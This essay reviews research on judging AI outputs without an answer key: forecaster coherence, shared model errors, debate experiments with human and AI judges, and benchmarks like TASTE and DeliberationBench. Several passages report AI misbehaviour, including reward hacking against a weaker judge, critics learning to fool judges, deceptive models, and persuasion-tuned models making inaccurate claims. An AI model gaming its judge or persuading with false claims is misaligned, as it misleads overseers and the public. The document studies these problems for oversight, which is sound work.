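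One way to measure violations is to imagine betting against the model. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a bettor could sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

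In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten such rules to a range of AI forecasters and compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on resolved questions. Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
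|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two events together | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The simplest check was a poor guide on one set of questions, while the check on conditional probabilities did well on both. Part of the correlation exists because better models do better on tests in general. The models' error rates on a general exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not much lower than the correlations for the ten rules combined.

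Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, later found a closer match between coherence and accuracy. They asked 15 models for the chances that a share price would move by various amounts the next day. A bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most coherent model and 20 cents against the least coherent. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Even so, a forecaster can pass several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including the one on negation, by always answering 50%.

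Both studies compared whole models, so the correlations help to choose a forecaster. They don't tell an overseer whether a particular forecast is right.

Studies disagree about how inconsistent current models are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested questions reliably. But Andrews and Sarkar found incoherence in every model family they tested, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how researchers ask the questions.

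Making a model consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies that a bettor could exploit, much as coherentization adjusted the probabilities of British intelligence analysts. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used in the adjustment, but they didn't reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to repair the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could search the news.

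| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the ordering rule |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask another model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |

Under the ordering rule, for instance, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. The second repair made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. The last one worked best overall, but its improvement in accuracy shrank to 2.7% without the reasoning behind each forecast. Yuan and colleagues trained the reconciling model partly on how earlier questions had turned out, so its success doesn't show that consistency alone can replace ground truth.

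Training a model on outcomes can also make its forecasts more consistent, even when consistency isn't rewarded. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 questions drawn from the news, rewarding it for accuracy and calibration. Its long-term forecasts, on questions running up to 2028, became 44% more consistent by one measure and 19% by another. Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency more than enforcing consistency improves accuracy.

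### When everyone is wrong together

All these methods can give high marks to a group that shares a false belief. For example, two teams might both give a true claim a 10% chance while one forecaster gives it 80%.

| Forecast | Squared distance from the other team's median | Brier score if the truth came out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Reciprocal scoring ranks the two forecasts in the wrong order. Consistency checks don't help, since the teams can pass them by giving the claim 10% and its negation 90%. The Bayesian truth serum might help, but only if the right answer is more common than people expect. If 95% of people reject a true claim and everyone predicted that 90% would, the wrong answer gets the higher score, since rejecting the claim scores log(0.95/0.90) = 0.05 and accepting it scores log(0.05/0.10) = −0.69.

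A forecaster's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is individual. If the two are unrelated and the individual errors average out to zero, then on average:

squared error = (shared error)² + (individual error)²

A forecaster's distance from a large team's median reflects only that forecaster's individual error. Reciprocal scoring can therefore reward people for reducing their own errors, but it can't detect an error the whole team shares. In the Covid-19 forecasts, the shared error was roughly 99,000 deaths.

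AI models may well share more errors than people do, because companies train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate the problem, because the paper measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and some outcomes surprise everyone. Two forecasters who say 50% for every coin toss have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither has made a mistake. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

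Questions with fixed answers avoid the problem of chance outcomes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of such questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random errors would match only a third of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Similarly, the nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes. Buying forecasts from several leading companies is therefore a weak protection against shared errors.

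Researchers have tested a few remedies. Qiu and colleagues worried that peer prediction might reward answers for resembling the majority's, so they repeated their tests with participants from different model families, and separately with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. The method still distinguished honest models from deceptive ones. This is reassuring about lies, but the poor results in general knowledge suggest that mistakes shared by honest models remain a problem. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of one model, but averaging can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

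Karger and colleagues describe another proposal, in which forecasters would predict what each of four schools of thought about China would say, instead of predicting one panel's median answer. Forecasters would then have to understand the minority views as well. But predicting every school accurately doesn't show which school is right.

Training on real outcomes has the best evidence behind it, because outcomes can show that a belief is false even when every forecaster shares it. But it can correct only errors that affect forecasts on questions that resolve. If every model shares a false belief about the next century that never affects a forecast about next month, the training won't correct it.

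## AI debates before judges who already hold a view

A debater who argues against the popular answer might expose a mistake that everybody shares, which scores based on comparing people's answers can't do. In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, usually over several rounds, and a judge decides which answer is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. In most experiments the assigned answer is wrong about half the time.

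Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The proposal rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If one system falsely claims that a drug is safe, it has to explain away every trial that found harm, while its opponent needs only one such trial that the judge can understand. If lying is generally at this disadvantage, honesty is the best way to win, and a system that learns to win debates will learn to be honest.

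But a good argument also has to persuade the judge, and a judge who already believes the drug is safe may dismiss the damaging trial. Similarly, the people who read about the explosion on the USS Iowa gave more weight to evidence for what they already believed.

Early experiments mostly ignored the judge's beliefs. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters helped judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

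### Covid-19 claims before believers and sceptics

From a pool of 650 people, Rahman and colleagues selected 34 judges who held mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. The judges read a claim and said whether they thought it was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could cite reference sources, and gave a second verdict. The judges completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

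| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10 points |

Debate made both groups about 7 points more accurate. Its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptical judges. The leads differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The lead among sceptical judges could be due to chance (p = 0.2), and so could the difference between the two groups (p = 0.13).

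In the paper's consultancy sessions, the mainstream judges went wrong by accepting too many false answers. When the consultant argued for a false answer, they accepted it 71% of the time, compared with 53% for the sceptics. When the consultant was right, the two groups accepted its answer about equally often (86% and 82%). Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities also tend to trust a fluent AI system that cites scientific papers.

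The breakdown also shows that debate's advantage depends on how often the consultant is right. Across both groups, judges finished with the right answer 84% of the time after hearing a consultant argue for the right answer and 37% of the time after hearing one argue for the wrong answer. If they responded the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would be right in 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37 = 70% of cases, matching their score after debate. Many AI systems are right more than 70% of the time on questions with known answers, so comparing debate with a consultant that is wrong half the time is a fairly weak test.

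Debate also left judges better calibrated than consultancy did, but they were still overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.231, slightly worse than the 0.21 they would have scored had they reached the same verdicts but stated 70% confidence every time.

### Trusting an AI system that is usually right

People who use AI systems often start with a belief about the system as well as one about the topic. *Confirmation bias*, from a team led by the company Modulo Research, reports an experiment on this with 106 freelancers and 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw the answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and knew that the model was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of the freelancers also received questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking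 its answer.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The freelancers were right 74% of the time without the suggested questions and 73% with them, so they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. One participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct," after finding nothing against a wrong answer.

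It can be reasonable to trust an answer more after looking for problems and finding none. Suppose a search exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident should become 81% confident if the search finds nothing, and drop to zero if it exposes the answer as wrong. Their average confidence in wrong answers would then fall from 75% to 57% (0.7 × 81%). The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which is a sign of bias unless they had trusted GPT-4 too little at the start.

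The suggested questions may have failed because they weren't very good. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

A smaller experiment in the same paper came closer to debate. People who talked to an older model were right 69% of the time, and people who also read one AI-written argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time. In open consultancy, a model argues for the answer it thinks is right. The team knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. The team's own methods were much simpler than a full debate, so their failure is little evidence about whether debate could beat it.

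### A starting score below one half

The largest experiment on human judges' prior beliefs used less familiar subjects. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed the judgments of 507 people on claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded exploratory research and decided such flights weren't viable. In the main condition, they read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about the specific statements and chose again.

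Accuracy in this condition rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting score was below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements because many people had a general belief that led them to the wrong answer. The researchers had written each false specific statement to fit the false general one, and had kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about equal. At the start, the 47 people with a true general belief chose the right specific statement 61.7% of the time, and the 45 with a false one did so 20.0% of the time.

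This makes the improvement harder to interpret. Accuracy would have risen to 50% even if the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, and the final score of 53 right answers out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.18). But confusion would have changed people's answers in both directions, which didn't happen.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
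| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

After a debate, nearly five times as many people moved to the right answer as moved away from it. After consultancy, about as many people moved each way, but people became considerably more confident. These changes are better evidence for debate than the final scores, which are too close to tell apart with groups of this size. People who began with a false general belief were right only 44% of the time after the debate, which corrected some of them but left most of the wrong answers unchanged.

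### Whether the correction spreads

Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit transfers to related questions. Another 89 people answered a question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same subject. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, the new question might concern an aircraft accident in 2000. Participants were right 50.6% of the time on the first question and 58.4% of the time on the second.

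The second questions may have been easier. A control group that answered them without reading a debate would have shown whether they were, but the study didn't have one. The reported p-value of 1.0 compares the 58.4% with guessing, after a correction for running many tests, so it doesn't test the rise. Without the correction it would be about 0.14, which is still weak evidence that people did better than chance.

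The argument for transfer is that this group's final score was almost the same as the main group's 57.6%. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment might not have detected it if this group had done much worse. Debate may well correct people's wider beliefs, but these results don't show that it does.

### Votes and discussions among people

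One person's verdict after a debate is unreliable, and a majority vote among several people can be more or less accurate. If three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is 0.37 for p = 0.41 and 0.62 for p = 0.58. Voting therefore lowers accuracy when most judges start out wrong, and raises it once a debate has brought the average judge's chance of being right above one half.

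Carro and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements were statistically significant (p = 0.028). After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple one. The researchers formed the groups from existing data, so no group voted together.

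Confident judges were right more often. Among people who had read a debate on the question they were answering, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% for those who were at least 75% confident. An organisation could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest to someone better informed.

Group discussion helped less. In another condition, 127 people read the debate and then discussed the question in small groups. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

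*Knowledge Is More Than Performance* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) found that discussion greatly helped medical students answer medical questions. Students who talked in groups of three improved from 75.4% to 85.2%, while students who answered twice without talking barely changed. The most likely reason for the contrast with Carro and colleagues' results is that the medical students knew different things. Carro and colleagues' participants weren't experts and had all read the same debate, so they had little new to tell each other.

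### When AI models are the judges

Many companies would like AI models to do the judging because people are slow and expensive. Two models without special instructions judged Rahman and colleagues' Covid-19 claims correctly 69.8% and 70.7% of the time after a debate, about as often as people did. The researchers then told GPT-4o to judge as someone with a participant's age, politics, education and beliefs about Covid-19. With these personas, it was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't.

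These scores are a reason to consider AI judges, but the personas didn't make the models judge like the people they imitated. The persona judges agreed with the human judges on 66% of the debates. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time would agree on about 61% even if their errors were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people slightly more often, on 68%. So a company couldn't use such personas to predict what sceptical members of the public would conclude. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges, so their evidence about people is limited to Covid-19.

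Carro and colleagues got much less encouraging results from AI judges. These are the scores of judges to whom they had given no particular belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The only statistically significant changes were a gain for GPT-5.2 and a loss for Gemma, a small open model. Most of the larger models already answered most of the questions correctly, so a debate could correct few of their answers but could still mislead them.

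The researchers therefore instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs, to make them more like the human judges. Among models assigned a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model to answer authentically from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that doesn't change its mind may be unresponsive to good arguments, or it may be following the instruction to answer from its assigned perspective.

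### Correct minorities in uniform panels

Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels that discussed each debate before giving a final verdict. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers gave a bare majority one general belief and the rest the opposite one. Judges who were in the minority after the debate often switched to the majority's view, and those with the true belief did so more often than those with the false one.

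| Panel | Minority with true belief gave up the right answer | Minority with false belief adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Low confidence doesn't explain this, because in the uniform panels of three, the minority judges with true beliefs were slightly more confident than those with false ones. Wrong answers may have been more persuasive, or the models may have followed instructions more faithfully when told to hold a false belief. The difference in panels of three could also be due to chance, since it wasn't significant once the researchers accounted for confidence (p = 0.22).

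Requiring the panel to reach consensus reduced accuracy more. When two of three identical judges began with the true belief, the panel's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during discussion. Human groups showed no comparable loss. About 5.5% of people changed from right to wrong during discussion, and 4.7% from wrong to right.

Mixed panels of seven improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. Their judges came from several model families and also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Sheffer and colleagues attribute the failure of their own AI groups to a lack of variety. In their trios of leading models, the best model's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 78.5% after a discussion, and they found that the models had very little complementary knowledge.

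### What the judge can check

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge whose verdicts are used in training to teach another model which answers are good. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. Because no model had to defend an assigned answer, the comparison with consultancy was fairer than in the Covid-19 experiment.

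Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairs of models, improving the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights spotting right and wrong answers equally. It made no difference in the other two pairs. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have approved. This matters in training, because a model rewarded for bad work learns to produce more of it.

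In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were a witness's testimony. Because the unsuccessful pairs lacked both conditions, it's impossible to tell from these five pairs which one matters more. Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit with fewer resources.

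The main obstacle to applying this result to unsettled questions is that the judge must be able to check the critic's claims. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through that input to check. If a critic says that voter ID laws deter too many eligible voters, it may be impossible to check during the debate how many they deter, and how many is too many depends on the judge's values.

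Training may also teach models to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained alone on a weaker judge's scores quickly learned to get high marks for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Debate kept the judge accurate throughout training and produced a better model. But the results also indicate that the critic is liable to learn to fool the judge instead if the players are not restricted. The researchers could detect all this because the problems had known answers.

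### Errors that debaters could exploit

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily rhetoric can sway human judges. Each of their 369 participants read an AI debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a style of argument designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers gave these styles to truthful and untruthful sides equally often, so the styles made winning a debate a less reliable sign of being right.

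The size of this effect may not be typical, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. But training a system to win debates would select for effective rhetoric in much the same way.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used the manipulative style. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdicts, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more inclined to call it biased. The difference therefore may not mean that warning judges about rhetoric would protect them.

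Speaking order also seemed to matter. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, each with a fixed first speaker, so these figures compare one pair of stories with another, and some of the gap may be due to the stories themselves. In experiments with AI judges, the second speaker had the advantage. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem in 2026 by having both debaters write at the same time and presenting each debate in both orders.

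### Debates on subjective questions

Every accuracy figure for debate so far comes from claims with known answers, and even those answer keys aren't perfect. Carro and colleagues, for example, wrote their own statements about science, and no subject experts checked them. Whether the results carry over to unsettled questions depends on how similar those questions are to ones with known answers.

An earlier experiment by the same group measured persuasiveness instead of accuracy. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also other contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times, then reworded it. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a stable answer,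 and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. This selection probably removed many of the most finely balanced questions. The models then debated one another before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

With no answer key, Carro and colleagues measured who won, and under what conditions:

- When a model could choose its side and read a description of a judge who disagreed with it, it often switched to the judge's side. Without a description, it rarely switched.
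- When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings.
- OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of the time, even though each model argued both sides of every question when they wrote simultaneously.
- In those simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same answer to a question about 85% of the time, whoever was debating.

Some of these measures can reveal a faulty procedure even without a known correct answer. If swapping the speakers changes the verdict, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong or arbitrary. A judge that gives the same verdict after the swap may have recognised the better case each time, or it may have held an opinion from the start and ignored the debate.

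The experiment also tested the premise about lying more directly than studies with answer keys do. A debater who defends a false claim isn't lying if it believes the claim, and it may then argue as well as an honest opponent. Models won more often when they argued for what they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the premise. But when another model compared individual arguments without knowing what the writer believed, it rated the ones that went against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

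A simpler explanation for the wins is that the judge probably shared many of the debaters' opinions, because the companies that make these models train them on similar text. A debater arguing for its own belief would then often be defending a view the judge already held. The researchers didn't measure the judge's beliefs beforehand, though they suggest doing so in future. That would let them look only at questions on which the judge initially disagreed with the debater. An advantage for sincere arguments on those questions would be much better evidence that lies are harder to defend. It still wouldn't show that the sincere arguments were correct, since a model can be sincerely wrong about a moral question.

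## Expert agreement, public deliberation and even-handedness as standards for AI answers

People who build and test AI systems have to decide which answers are good enough, even on moral and political questions with no settled answer. Some check whether a model agrees with experts. Others check whether it changes people's minds the way careful public discussion would, or whether it treats opposing political sides alike.

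### Agreement with experts

Whether a research project is worth doing depends partly on facts, such as whether the experiment will work, and partly on how much the problem matters. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models prefer the same proposals as experienced AI safety researchers. When Anthropic announced the test, it said that human judgment has to serve as ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify, but that humans often disagree. This use of "ground truth" is looser than the one defined earlier, because the answer key consists of opinions.

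Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 prompts, 135 in total. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them, with four researchers scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and saying how confident they were. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

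Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

People choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Overall agreement was slightly lower after discussion. It was clearly above chance only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion.

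The team therefore kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart. They used no proposal in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, each labelled with that researcher's preference. Scores from researchers outside the discussion implied the same preference 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human performance. The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

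A simple calculation shows why the filtering was necessary. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher independently picks it 87% of the time. Two researchers then agree in 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of cases, and a perfect judge would match the labels 87% of the time. For the unfiltered preferences, with 53% agreement, the same calculation implies that each researcher picks the better proposal only 62% of the time. A perfect judge would then match only 62% of the labels, 12 percentage points more than guessing, which would make the test almost useless.

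The comparison slightly favors the humans, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model worked alone.

### Scoring below chance

In November 2026, Sarah Wang ran TASTE again on newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

Bad luck could explain a score like that. On 92 pairs, someone who guesses will score below 45% about one time in six and below 40% about one time in 40. If twenty guessers took the test, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one scored below 40%. The real uncertainty is larger because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

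If a model kept scoring below chance on new pairs, luck would no longer be a good explanation. A model can't reliably pick the proposal that experts reject unless it responds to some real difference between the two. Reversing its verdicts would turn a judge that matches 40% of labels into one that matches 60%.

Something like this seems to have happened to Fable 5 on part of the test. Baig and colleagues asked both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. But when both proposals came from the same prompt, the models' justifications suggested 42% of the time that the prompt had driven their choice. Fable 5 matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Since it scored 60% overall, it must have matched only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals shared a prompt. When Baig and colleagues removed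 the prompt, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

A model could also score below chance because it was right and the researchers were wrong. Whether this or a bad habit explains the result can't be told from the agreement score alone. To find out, one would have to carry out the proposals and see which produced better research, and people might still disagree about which results mattered.

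### The cases that the filter removes

A more serious problem with using TASTE as a model for oversight is that its filter discards most of the unsettled cases. Almost any competent researcher can help an overseer with an easy choice, but confident experts disagree on the difficult ones, and a high score on the 92 pairs wouldn't show that a model handles those well.

Baig and colleagues can reply that a label on a pair that divides experts carries hardly any information, so a test has to start where experts agree. They also used transcripts of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In about a third of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found the text confusing or not known about earlier work. Better preparation could prevent most of these disagreements. In 23% of cases, the researchers expected different results, such as when a technique is applied to new situations.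 In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and no experiment would resolve those differences.

When a disagreement is about what will happen, judgment can be scored by results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The models chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It matched the best human attempts, which used 2.3 times as much computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

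This is compatible with the poor scores on TASTE. Sherburn fixed the problem in advance and measured how efficiently a model solved it, whereas Baig and colleagues' researchers also had to judge whether a problem was worth solving. A model may be excellent at solving problems but poor at judging which are worth solving, or it may be good at both but have different priorities from ten particular researchers.

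### Influence that resembles public deliberation

Experts have no special authority on questions such as how high taxes should be. A deliberative poll is designed to show what the public would think about such a question if people had time to study it. The organisers recruit a random sample of citizens and survey their views. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts with competing views. Afterwards, the organisers survey them again.

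*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses these polls to evaluate chatbots. If talking to a chatbot moves people's views in the same direction as deliberation did, the paper treats that as provisional evidence that the chatbot's influence is good. People who disagree about a policy can accept this standard as long as they agree that the poll was a fair process.

The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concerned rules for chatbots, and the rest concerned voting, climate and energy, or taxes and benefits. 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six chatbots, and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters were supposed to discuss the topic with the chatbot, and the rest talked about travel.

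About 44% of the people who discussed the topic said the chatbot had changed their views. The average shift on each proposal correlated with the shift in the earlier poll, both for chatbot rules (p = 0.01) and for the other subjects (p = 0.02). The travel group showed no significant correlation (p = 0.26 and 0.46). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the content of the discussions caused the similarity. This is plausible, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't prove that the groups differ, especially when one group is only a third the size of the other.

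The six chatbots had very similar effects on opinion, although people liked some much more than others. For instance, they rated GPT-5's conversations lower than most other models' for accuracy and enjoyment. A company therefore couldn't use satisfaction ratings to tell how its chatbot was influencing people.

In the deliberative polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, but after the chatbot conversations it barely changed (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than someone from the other party to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this explanation.

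### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation between two sets of opinion shifts can hide a constant push in one direction. The following invented example has two chatbots and four proposals, and each number is the average change in support.

| Proposal | Deliberative poll | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Second | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Third | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
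| Fourth | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

Chatbot B has the same effect as chatbot A, plus an extra 0.5 points of support for every proposal. Both have a correlation of 0.96 with the poll, because adding the same amount to every number leaves a correlation unchanged. But chatbot B increases support for the fourth proposal, which deliberation made less popular. If all four proposals would relax the rules on AI companies, the extra support would be the kind of influence that people worry about.

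Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences on individual proposals, particularly any that benefit the company that made the model. This would probably catch chatbot B. An evaluator should also report the average difference between the chatbot's shifts and the poll's. Chatbot A's shifts are on average 0.15 points further towards less support than the poll's, and chatbot B's are 0.35 points further towards more support.

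A deeper objection is that deliberation may lead people to the wrong conclusion. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials and the experts, and a chatbot with better information could rightly move people the other way. Information also goes out of date, so the researchers left out immigration and several other issues. They accept most of this and advise companies not to train models to match the polls. They claim only that a mismatch is a reason to investigate. That seems right, though it makes the benchmark more useful for flagging possible problems than as a standard that an answer can meet.

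### Persuasion and accuracy

Other research gives a good reason to check a chatbot's facts as well as its effect on opinion. In a study published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues, 707 in all, with 19 AI models. They then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

"The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" found that training a model for persuasion could make it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions could make it up to 27% more so. Models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

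This combination makes oversight harder, because readers often take an answer full of specific evidence as a sign of care. It also limits what a comparison with deliberation can show. If two chatbots shifted opinion on a tax proposal by the same amount, they would get the same score in the comparison, even if one used accurate figures and the other used invented ones.

DeliberationBench asked people to treat its chatbots, which had no persuasive aim, as discussion partners. People's opinions shifted modestly compared with studies in which models were told to persuade. A company or campaign could easily give the same models different instructions, so the results may not apply to chatbots meant to persuade.

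### Treating both sides alike

The usual way to test a model for political even-handedness is to send it two requests that differ only in which side they favour, then compare the answers. Forum AI's voter ID prompts worked this way.

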